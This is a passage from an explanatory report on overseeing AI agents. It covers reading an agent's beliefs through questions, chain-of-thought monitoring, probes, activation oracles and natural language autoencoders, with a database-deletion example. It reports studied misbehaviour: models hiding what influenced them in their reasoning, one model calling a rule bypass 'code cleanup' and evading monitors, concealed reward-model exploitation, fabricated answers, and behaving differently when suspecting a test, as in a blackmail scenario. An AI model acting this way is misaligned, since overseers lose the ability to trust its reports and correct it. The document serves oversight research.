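The second forecast is the useful one because the agent can test it with a harmless command before it deletes anything. Some beliefs can't be tested this way. The agent may never see a result that contradicts its claims about what the operator really wanted, or about what would have happened if it had waited, so even a well-calibrated agent could be wrong about these all the time.

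An agent rewarded for correct predictions may learn to run checks whose results it already knows. Reviewers should therefore look at what the agent predicted as well as how often it was right.

### Asking the agent questions

An overseer can ask the system about a particular belief. *Seeing Isn't Believing* does this by adding a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the key currently in the box?", to the end of an agent's history. The researchers read the scores that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word, rather than its written answer. The difference between these scores is the logarithm of the odds of "yes". An operator can add the question to a copy of the history so that it doesn't affect what the agent does next.

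The wording of a question can itself favour one answer. To correct for this, the researchers ask the same question without the history and subtract the result:

β = [yes − no, with the history] − [yes − no, without it]

Suppose the question is "Is this database in use?" The score for "yes" is 1.5 below the score for "no" with the history, and 3.0 below it without the history. The raw answer is "no", but β is +1.5 because what the agent has seen has moved it towards "yes".

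The correction removes both the effect of the wording and part of the model's prior. Without any history, the model's answer still reflects what it learned in training about databases in general. In the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule, subtracting the prior from the posterior leaves only the weight of the evidence. If the first database agent's prior of 0.90 had come from training, that agent would have the same β as the second, because both saw evidence that favoured a test copy five to one. A reviewer should therefore keep both scores as well as the difference, since the raw score is closer to what the agent believes and β shows how far the case at hand has changed that belief.

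The researchers used the method to find out why agents in the household text game sometimes overlook things. They collected 100 cases in which an agent had ignored something it had just observed, such as a knife on the table, and measured the relevant belief at three moments. Before the previous action, the agents had no clear belief either way. After the action, but before they saw its result, they had formed a strong and wrong belief. Seeing the result corrected that belief only slightly. The paper calls this *belief inertia*.

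When the researchers added a correct description of the situation to the history, the measured belief became correct and the agents succeeded more often. This fits the idea that the false belief caused the failures, but the added text could also have helped in other ways.

The paper's remedy is to have the agent write what it expected, compare this with what it observed, and then write an updated belief. This improved results in all the reported comparisons, for example from 70.8% to 79.1% for one small model on unfamiliar household tasks. The written expectation is weaker evidence for an overseer than ANTE's forecast, which is recorded before the result exists. In the paper's formulas, the model already has the new observation when it writes what it expected, so it could adjust the expectation to fit.

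### Reasoning text and planted hints

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer or action. It often contains beliefs in plain words, such as "the name ends in 'test', so this is probably a copy". If the software pauses before carrying out the action, a reviewer or a second model can read the text in time to object. The text is a reliable guide to the decision only if it is *faithful*, meaning it reports what produced the decision.

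Researchers have tested this by asking a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer when given the hint, the hint influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention it. In a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first. The models then favoured the first option, but their stated reasoning did not mention the pattern, according to a summary by Raval and colleagues. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes later tests in which models used hints about the answer itself but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning texts.

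These experiments used models that are now out of date. OpenAI has since run a broader set of tests on GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, states that Astra's *monitorability*, or how well a monitor can work out what a model did and why from the text it produces, is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the measurements described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra performs a task and GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the monitor, answers a question about it. Some questions ask whether a planted change influenced the answer, as in the hint experiments. Others ask which steps Astra took to solve a problem, or whether its work has some property, such as cheating on a programming test. The score counts both how often the monitor catches the behaviour and how often it correctly reports its absence, so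 a monitor can't score well by flagging everything.

When the monitor read only the reasoning, it did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of text. Most of the gap arose because Astra's reasoning was often short and sometimes empty, so it left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed at longer lengths.

The gap did not close in two sets of tests. The planted change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning cited grounds that seemed unrelated to the change, the same failure as in 2023. In one of these sets, Astra admitted the influence in its final answers more often than Sol did, so the reasoning is not always more honest than the final answer. In some impossible coding tasks, Astra described a way around the rules as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more openly called it a bypass.

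A monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra hid confidential figures more conspicuously when both models leaked them in a test. OpenAI also reports that Astra can control the content of its reasoning better than earlier models and sometimes evades monitors when told to.

OpenAI adds that its worst findings come from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra respects security restrictions more often than Sol does. OpenAI tested its own model and used another of its models as the monitor, which is some reason for caution about the exact figures, but a company has little reason to invent such a decline.

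### When the model needs to reason in writing

The best argument for still reading this text is that some tasks are too long for a model to solve without it. If the model needs a result many steps later, it writes the result down and reads it back. Removing or falsifying the text would then damage the answer, so the text is likely to contain what the decision depended on.

The evidence mostly supports this. OpenAI found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, and found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which tests monitors on difficult physics questions, cites a related result from a benchmark called MonitorBench, where monitors did worse when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an extra condition shaped the steps in between. There is some disagreement, as the title of *Chain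 of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) shows.

A dangerous belief may take so little reasoning that the system never writes it down for an overseer to read. An agent that compares twelve configuration files to find out which program uses a database will probably write down what it finds in each, but one that sees a name ending in "test" can assume the database is disposable without writing anything. Assumptions from training are therefore among the beliefs least likely to appear in the text. The range of tasks that models can do without written reasoning is also growing. OpenAI reports a large increase in this range for Astra, measured with written reasoning turned off, though it has no current plans to offer that setting to customers.

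If an agent's written reasoning doesn't mention an unchecked assumption, that is still some evidence that the agent isn't relying on one. In an invented example, an agent has a 20% chance of relying on an unchecked assumption, and when it does, it mentions the assumption 60% of the time. If the text doesn't mention one, the probability that the agent is relying on one falls from 20% to about 9%, which is still too high to let it delete a live database. If the text does mention the assumption, the reviewer can stop the command and check.

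Future models may write less of their reasoning in a form that people can read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses *looped transformers*, networks that run the same layers repeatedly, which lets them do more computation before writing anything. OpenAI is fairly sure that this design did not cause Astra's increased control over its reasoning text. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

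### Whether models have privileged access to their own states

All of these methods except the separate programs ask a language model to describe its own beliefs. Researchers disagree about whether these descriptions draw on internal information, or whether an outsider with the same text could guess just as well. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains this kind of *privileged access* with the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it.

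Some experiments suggest that models have privileged access to facts about themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), used a more direct method called *concept injection*. He added a pattern that represents a concept to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything, which they sometimes did. Lindsey accepts that some of what models report about themselves is *confabulation*, meaning specific, plausible but false statements.

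*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) supports a causal link between changes to a model's internal states and the model's reports. It alters those states while leaving the visible text the same, and it examines only the first token of the reply, so the model cannot infer the answer from what it has already written.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that this kind of evidence is not enough. One experiment they re-examined concerns conflicts between what a model learned in training and what its context claims, for instance that the capital of France is Rome. The original researchers measured how strongly each belief was present inside the model, sorted the cases into three groups, and asked the model to predict which group each case belonged to. They took its success as a sign that it could examine its own beliefs.

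Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the same task. It received only basic representations of two words, such as "France" and "Rome", and had no access to the prompt or the model's later computations. The classifier was right 50% and 55% of the time on two versions of the labels, compared with 46% and 54% for the model, Llama 3-70B. The labels were predictable from the words alone, so the model's success is not evidence of introspection.

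As a control for concept injection, Singh and colleagues also ran trials in which they left the activations alone and used the prompt to push the model towards a concept. Four openly available models often reported this as tampering with their activations, even when instructed to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that these models may notice that something is unusual without monitoring their own states. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) makes a related objection to Lindsey's results, that models can detect an injection without being able to identify the concept. Neither point settles what the Claude models did, since Singh and colleagues could not test the model Lindsey used.

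The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. That seems right, and it means an overseer can't treat a self-report as a reliable measurement of what the system believes.

For many purposes, an overseer doesn't need the model to have privileged access to its own beliefs. Singh and colleagues mention a philosophical account on which people answer "do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. A language model can do the same. When an operator asks whether a database is in use, the model can answer by examining the evidence in its context, and its answer will often match the belief it would act on. This works best before the action, while the context is the same. A question like "how much did you rely on your notes from earlier jobs?" is different, because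 the answer depends on how the model processed its context, not on the database. The operator can get better evidence by removing the notes and seeing whether the agent still tries to delete the database.

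## Reading beliefs from a model's internal activations

An agent's written reasoning can leave out the assumption it acts on, and its answers about itself may be guesses. Researchers have therefore looked for beliefs in the model's activations, the lists of numbers the network computes for each token. Each layer updates these lists, and the last layer's output determines the next token. Activations in earlier layers may contain conclusions the model has already reached, such as that a database appears safe to delete.

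Several methods turn a model's activations into something a person can read. They differ most in whether someone has to know beforehand which belief to look for.

### Probes, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders

A *linear probe* answers one question, which an engineer has to choose in advance. To find out whether an agent believes a database is in use, the engineer collects activations from many earlier cases and labels each one "in use" or "unused". Software then fits a weight for every number in the activation, as in a lender's logistic regression:

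p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the activation, w·h is the weighted sum of its numbers, b is a constant, and the output p is the probability of "in use". Probes take little computation, so an operator could apply one to every token. But nobody knows what the model believed, so the labels usually record whether each database really was in use. A probe trained on them may therefore pick up a clue in the activation that the model itself did not act on.

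A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of the small open model Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", which they could use internally but not reveal. Probes identified the word almost perfectly from the activations, even when the prompt was unrelated to it. But the probes were fitted and tested on examples from the same copies, so they may have learned to recognise each copy rather than its word. An engineer should test a probe on servers and jobs not used to train it.

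The *logit lens* needs no question and no training. A language model ends its work by multiplying the final activation by a fixed matrix, W, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The logit lens does this early, with an activation h from a middle layer:

scores = softmax(W × norm(h))

The function norm rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of tokens. If "unused" ranked near the top while the agent was reading the database's name, that would hint at what the agent believes. But the list often shows only what the model is about to write, and a belief such as "test copy that the finance team has started to use" does not fit into a single token. In early layers the top tokens usually make no sense, because the model stores information there in a different form from the one the matrix can decode.

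A *sparse autoencoder* learns its own list of concepts. It is a small network that rebuilds each activation by adding up a few patterns from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The patterns d are called *features*. Each f is the strength of one feature, and most are zero. Training uses only unlabeled activations. Afterwards, a person or another model examines the texts that activate each feature most strongly and names the feature. A reviewer might then find a feature named "test data" active where nobody had thought to look for it.

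Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that all three methods can express only the concepts in a fixed inventory. A sparse autoencoder can reveal an unexpected belief only if its dictionary contains the right feature.

### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It is usually a copy of the model being inspected with a small set of extra weights. A reviewer could ask it, "Does the model think this database is in use?" and get an answer in ordinary words.

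Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe how the activations get in. The software records the target model's activations at the last ten tokens of its prompt. The oracle's own prompt contains ten placeholders followed by the question, and at each placeholder the software adds one recorded activation, h, to the oracle's own activation, r:

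new r = r + s × ‖r‖ × h / ‖h‖

The bars stand for the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow, so the formula keeps the direction of h and gives it the length of r. The factor s is normally 1. The first oracles of this kind were trained on about a million examples, each pairing activations with a desired output. An oracle can then take new questions without more training.

The reviewer still has to think of the question, and the question can suggest an answer. When Anthropic researchers trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of the question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a reply on electronic locks.

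Asking an oracle to state its confidence from 0 to 100 also gave no useful signal of whether its answer was right in tests by Torrielli and colleagues. They tested four oracles on models that each had one of 20 secret words, and the oracles named the right word in 17% to 65% of cases. For a model hiding the word "blue", one oracle gave a right answer and a wrong one, both with 100% confidence.

Asking the same question twenty times worked better. In that example, the most common answer made up 75% of the twenty responses when it was right and 10% when it was wrong. If the auditor knows the possible answers, the best method is to have the software score each one directly. This made every oracle more accurate, and more than doubled accuracy in the best case, partly because vague words such as "secret" could no longer be chosen over the correct word. For the database agent, the candidates might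 be "test copy", "live" and "undecided". As with the programs that track beliefs for an agent, this method can't select a possibility that is missing from the list.

Accuracy also depends on the layer the activations come from. One of the oracles was right 41% of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through the target model, but only 6% with activations from halfway.

Bersia and Gaintseva found a more worrying failure when they trained oracles on the activations of their secret-keeping models. These oracles were worse at revealing a model's secret than oracles trained on other models. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time, and oracles trained on models with a different secret did so 71% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with the same secret did so only 35% of the time. Probes could still find the word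 inside these oracles, so they had received the information but learned not to report it.

The gap was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret, and these models were harder for every oracle to read. Still, the result matters for anyone who adapts a model for their business. Suppose fine-tuning has taught an agent that every database on a certain server is disposable. That belief would be present in every example used to train an oracle on that agent, so the oracle might learn to leave it out. It is safer to compare the oracle's answers with those of one trained on the original model.

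### How a natural language autoencoder works

A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, describes an activation without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to the company's Claude models. It uses two language models that both start as copies of the target model:

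- The *verbalizer*, AV, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
- The *reconstructor*, AR, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. It uses the target model's layers up to the one the activation came from.

The researchers train both models to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. They minimise this loss:

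L = E‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

The expression inside the bars is the difference between the original activation h and the rebuilt one. The error is the squared length of this difference, and E is the average over many activations and descriptions. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from those descriptions.

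A loss is hard to interpret on its own, so the researchers compare it with the error of a reconstructor that ignores the description and always guesses the average activation, h̄. The result is the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. An FVE of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than guessing the average.

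An untrained copy of a model has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so the verbalizer wrote nonsense at first. The researchers therefore began with a *warm start*, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbalizer to produce this list from the snippet's last activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. The warm start gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and training on the loss raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

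| Method | What training needs | Output | Must someone know the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations with labels for one question | A probability | Yes, before training |
| Logit lens | Nothing | Ranked tokens | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | Active features, which someone has to name | No |
| Activation oracle | Activations with questions and answers | An answer in words | Yes, when using it |
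| NLA | Activations, plus summaries for the warm start | A description in words | No |

### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

The loss rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true. Suppose the verbalizer writes "server maintenance, an unused test database, last backup on Tuesday", but there was no backup. The reconstructor may learn to ignore the third phrase and rebuild the activation well from the first two, in which case the description would score well despite the false statement.

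The FVE can rise even as the descriptions become garbled, as happened in some early runs without the warm start. A description can also score well by copying the original text, which tells a reviewer who already has the agent's context nothing new. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64.

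Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their two models had developed a private code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. Editing a description and feeding the result back into the target model can change what the model does, though this doesn't establish that each sentence in the description is true.

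The verbalizer is also a capable language model with its own knowledge. It could infer something from the activation that the target model never concluded, and report it as the target's belief. Probes and sparse autoencoders do much simpler arithmetic, so they are less able to add conclusions of their own.

### English prompts answered in Russian

During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language, and the written output didn't show why. One prompt that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so the word alone didn't explain the switch.

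According to the NLA descriptions, the model suspected that the user was not a native English speaker and that their first language was Russian. References to Russian appeared in the descriptions before the word "vodka" and long before the model wrote anything in Russian.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then examined five conversations, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. In every conversation, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer well before the switch, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. If the verbalizer's references to foreign users had been made up, they would be unlikely to match the right language each time.

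Since the belief often appeared before the prompt gave any plausible evidence for it, the researchers suspected the training data. Some faulty examples might pair a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. A model trained on such examples could better predict the answers by guessing which language the user "really" spoke. The researchers searched the data and found such examples. Retraining the model without them would be a stronger test, but the discovery is good support because the descriptions had led to a specific prediction about something outside the model.

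In the terms used for the database agents, the model had a bad prior. Its belief came almost entirely from training, so looking for stronger evidence in the prompt would have wasted time. The case also shows why a method that doesn't need a question is useful. Few reviewers would have thought to ask an oracle whether the model believed the user was Russian, and if asked, the oracle might have said yes because the question suggested it.

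Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports modest results from a more systematic test. The test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training included invented documents about the biases of *reward models*, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditing agent had to discover the knowledge behind such habits. Agents without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. A sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the idea that connected the habits. Since most audits failed even with an NLA, an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden knowledge.

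### Measuring an unspoken belief in being tested

Developers test models in staged scenarios, such as one in which the model discovers compromising information about an engineer who plans to shut it down. A model that believes it is being tested, a belief called *evaluation awareness*, may behave better than it would in real use. In one run of the shutdown scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer and didn't mention a test in its reasoning, but an NLA description of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

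To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and obtained a description for each token. A language model grader then marked the descriptions that expressed a belief about being tested, such as "This is a safety evaluation context", but not those that only remarked on format, such as a mention of an exam-style question. A transcript counted as aware of being tested if at least one of its 50 descriptions was marked. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

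| Transcripts | Share counted as aware |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill | 26% |
| Ordinary conversations on Claude.ai | Under 1% |
| Internal coding sessions | 4% (2 of 50) |

The model never mentioned a test in the destructive-coding transcripts. The NLA measure was above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. Both internal coding sessions that counted as aware were conversations about designing evaluations, so the method can count a discussion of tests as a belief that one is under way.

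The researchers could not directly check what the model believed, so they changed things that should make the belief stronger or weaker. For example, they compared tests with real use, as in the table. They also *steered* the model by adding a pattern to its activations, as in concept injection. The pattern came from the difference between a prompt that tells the model it is in a test and a similar prompt that does not. Adding it raised the measured awareness in all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered that measure.

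In a further experiment, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

These results are fairly convincing evidence that the measure rises and falls with the belief. But the 26% figure is not a probability, and it depends heavily on the rule that one marked description in 50 is enough to count a transcript as aware. If the grader wrongly marked one description in a thousand, independently each time, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware without any real awareness. The method can also miss the belief. In the blackmail test, the model stated its suspicion more often than the NLA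 detected it, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. Even descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion did not mention it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to use the NLA instead of asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test, which would take far fewer resources. Questioning may lead the model to reconsider the whole transcript and form a suspicion it did not have while acting, and a deceptive model may lie. The verbalizer gets only one activation at a time, so it has less material from which to draw new conclusions, though the researchers present this as speculation. A good probe might work as well.

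### What to trust in a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured confabulation by checking the descriptions' claims about the text the model had read. The verbalizer's rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the FVE rose. In one example, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned.

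The example is typical, since most false claims were at least related to the text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. For the database agent, a reviewer could give some weight to "routine clean-up of test data" if it appeared at eight of the last ten tokens, but very little to a single mention of "copy made for the March audit".

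On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstructor's output more than deleting a false one. The difference was too noisy to tell whether an individual claim was true.

All these checks concern claims about the text, which a reviewer can verify by reading it. Claims about what the model believed can't be verified this way, and nobody has measured how often they are false. This is a serious gap for oversight, because overseers use the tool to find out what the model believes. The best remedy so far is to look for evidence outside the description, as the researchers did when they searched the training data for mistranslated examples.

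De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, propose a model that takes an activation and writes a new text intended to produce a similar activation in the target. These outputs are easier to check because anyone with access to the target can run the text through it and measure the similarity. In one experiment, they built patterns for 334 known concepts and had another language model read eight outputs, then pick the right concept from ten options. It was correct 96% of the time with these texts and 93% with NLA descriptions, a difference small enough to be chance. The measurement confirms only that the text produces a similar activation, so a person still has to work out what the examples have in common and may get it wrong.

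Compute requirements also limit NLAs. Describing every token of a 10,000-token context would require generating about 5 million tokens of text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer contexts. Describing only the last 20 tokens before a delete command would require about 10,000, which is feasible but may miss the moment when the agent formed its belief. Training also takes substantial compute. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

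### Tests with known answers

Bazzani and Mossing built evaluations with known answers and ran them on Qwen3-8B. One tests for *latent knowledge*, which a model has but can't report. The researchers gave the model blog posts, old books and essays in English, and asked it for the blogger's age group, the book's historical period or the essay writer's native language. They worded each question 32 ways. For almost every wording, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text.

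The model had therefore encoded facts about the writers that it couldn't report when asked. An overseer who relied on asking would have underestimated how much information it held. The result may apply mainly to small models, because the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 answered far better from the text alone, which left less for an NLA to add.

Another evaluation tested whether a judge could tell from an NLA description that a planted hint had caused a model's mistake. Qwen3-8B received 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct answer, then one with the square next to a wrong answer. When it chose the wrong answer, the researchers removed the square to see whether its answer changed. The judge's estimates stopped improving early in the NLA's training, and none of the researchers' changes to the NLA helped much. The researchers suggest that activations may contain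 little information about what a model would have done otherwise. This fits another group's finding that such tools did not improve predictions of the effects of changed prompts.

The last evaluation is closest to an agent's everyday work. Qwen3-8B had to look up a fact, a citation or a status, but the necessary information was missing. The researchers kept the cases in which it made up an answer without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest the model represented its own answer as fake. The measure gave false positives in only about 1% of cases without fabrication. The results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

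The improved NLA differs from the original in three ways. Its verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted summary of activations from earlier tokens. In a short final stage of training, a judge also rewards true claims and penalises false ones. The improved version did better on most of the evaluations, and its claims about the text were substantially more accurate.

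The final stage has to be short because, when the judge scored claims throughout training, the verbalizer avoided mistakes by writing vague descriptions such as "academic event or presentation announcement". The judge also ignores claims it can't check, including those about the model's inner state. The improved NLA may therefore be no more reliable about what the agent believed, even though it is more reliable about what the agent read.

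Longer training could make the NLA less useful for auditing. Every evaluation the researchers tracked improved during the first 100 of 500 rounds. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the NLA became worse at revealing a book's period and the methods the model used to solve maths problems without writing out the steps. This is probably because a description has limited space, so details that help the reconstructor displace details that would help an auditor. Anyone who trains an NLA for oversight should therefore choose the version that does best on auditing tasks, even if a later one has a higher FVE.

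For long transcripts, Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens so that one description covers many tokens. This helped reveal fabrications, because signs of a made-up answer appeared throughout the passage, but it made secret words harder to find, because those showed up mostly at one position. An operator who doesn't know what kind of belief to look for would have to try averaging over different numbers of tokens.

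### Beliefs a model can put into words

Every method that ends in words depends on the model representing its beliefs in a form that words can express. Work that Anthropic published in July 2026 suggests that this is true of only a small part of what happens inside a model. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces a refinement of the logit lens called the *Jacobian lens*:

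scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

The added matrix J estimates how a small change in a middle layer's activation would affect the final activations at that token and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. The averaging separates concepts the model is ready to express from words it happens to be writing in one text. With J, the lens also gives readable results in earlier layers than the logit lens does, though results from the first third of the network remain mostly unintelligible. In its basic form, the lens still finds only concepts that fit into one token.

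Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the patterns found in this way represent a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. They seem to work like the "global workspace" proposed in neuroscience, a small shared store that many specialised processes can use. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it almost completely lost its ability to reason in several steps.

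In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish while researchers replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered French. Asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote in perfect Spanish.

So the model used one representation of the language to report and reason, and something else to write. If a reviewer had asked what it believed, its answer would have been honest but wrong about the representation guiding its writing. An agent that has done thousands of similar clean-up jobs might delete a database just as automatically, without drawing on the belief it would report. Nobody has established whether agents' commands work like this, but a deliberate plan with several steps is probably easier to read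 from activations than a habit.

The finding also casts doubt on FVE as a measure of how complete a description is. An NLA with an FVE of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained, and the concepts Claude reasons with make up less than a tenth of its activity. The two figures measure different things, but a description could plausibly have a high FVE and still omit the concept that determined a decision. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as its own hidden trigger, even when other methods can detect it.

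### Who can use these methods

All of these methods require access to the target model's activations or weights, which most companies that deploy a hosted model don't have. These companies can read the agent's reasoning and ask it questions, but they can't run even a simple probe on it.

Operators of open models have more choice, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and finished NLAs for several of these models. Blasi Núñez and colleagues worked with the NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Each NLA reads a single layer, such as layer 20 in the Qwen model, so an operator who stores only some activations needs to keep the ones from the layer its NLA reads. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also found that an NLA still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model, and that quality dropped noticeably only for the largest of the four. A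 company that has lightly fine-tuned an open model may therefore not need to train its own NLA.

A probe is probably the better choice for a single recurring question, such as whether an agent believes a database is live. It takes far less compute to run, and the company can measure the probe's error rate on cases from its own servers. An NLA is more useful after an incident or before a new agent goes into service, when nobody knows yet which belief to look for.

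Customers of a hosted model would need the provider to read its activations for them. A contract could require the provider to run an agreed method on decisions the customer flags and to hand over every resulting description. The customer would then depend on the provider for evidence about the provider's own product, as the NTSB depended on Uber. The measurements of Claude's evaluation awareness have the same weakness, because Anthropic made them on its own models and outsiders can't repeat them without access to the activations.

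## Testing whether a reported belief drove the decision

A description of an agent's activations can be accurate and still leave a reviewer unsure why the agent acted. Suppose the description for the database agent includes "an unused test copy". Before treating this as the reason for the deletion, the reviewer has to establish three things:

- The information was *present* in the agent's activations.
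- The agent *treated it as true*, and was not just considering the possibility or repeating words from its instructions.
- The decision *depended on it*, so the agent would probably have acted differently without it.

A probe or an NLA can test whether the information was present, if an engineer has checked the tool on cases with known answers.

It is harder to test whether the agent treated the information as true. An agent told to "never delete a live database" will represent the concept of a live database whether or not it believes this one is live. An engineer can add evidence that the database is live, such as a log of recent connections, and check that the measured belief that it isn't weakens. The engineer can also give a copy of the agent another task that depends on the same belief, such as listing the databases that need a backup. If the agent leaves the database off that list too,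 it is probably acting on a belief about the database.

The engineer needs a *counterfactual test* to find out whether the decision depended on the belief. In this test, the engineer changes one thing in the input or the model's internal state and measures whether the decision changes.

### Editing the input

A test of whether the agent's notes from earlier jobs led to the deletion has four steps:

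1. Run the model 30 times on the exact context from the decision record, with its commands disconnected from any real server. Count how often it issues the delete command.
2. Remove the notes and leave everything else unchanged.
3. Run the edited context 30 times and count again.
4. Repeat this with an edit that should not matter, such as removing a note about an unrelated job.

Each version needs to be run many times because a language model's word choices are partly random. If deletions fall from 28 in 30 runs to 6 without the notes, but only to 27 after the unrelated edit, the decision depended on the notes. Smaller differences may be due to chance, which can produce a gap of about 25 percentage points when each version is run 30 times and the model deletes in about half the runs.

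An edit that doesn't change the decision is harder to interpret. The first database agent deletes the database when its probability that the database is a test copy exceeds 0.80. Its notes raise its prior from 0.50 to 0.90, the name ending in "test" multiplies the odds by five, and the log of a recent connection divides them by five. The table gives the agent's probability and decision for each combination of evidence.

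| Evidence in the context | Without the connection log | With the connection log |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and name | 0.978, deletes | 0.90, deletes |
| Name only | 0.833, deletes | 0.50, stops |
| Notes only | 0.90, deletes | 0.64, stops |
| Neither | 0.50, stops | 0.17, stops |

Without the log, removing either the notes or the name doesn't stop the deletion, because the other is enough to keep the probability above 0.80. A reviewer who tried only these two edits would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. With the log, removing either one stops the deletion. Reviewers should also remove items together, and not assume that a result from one context applies to another.

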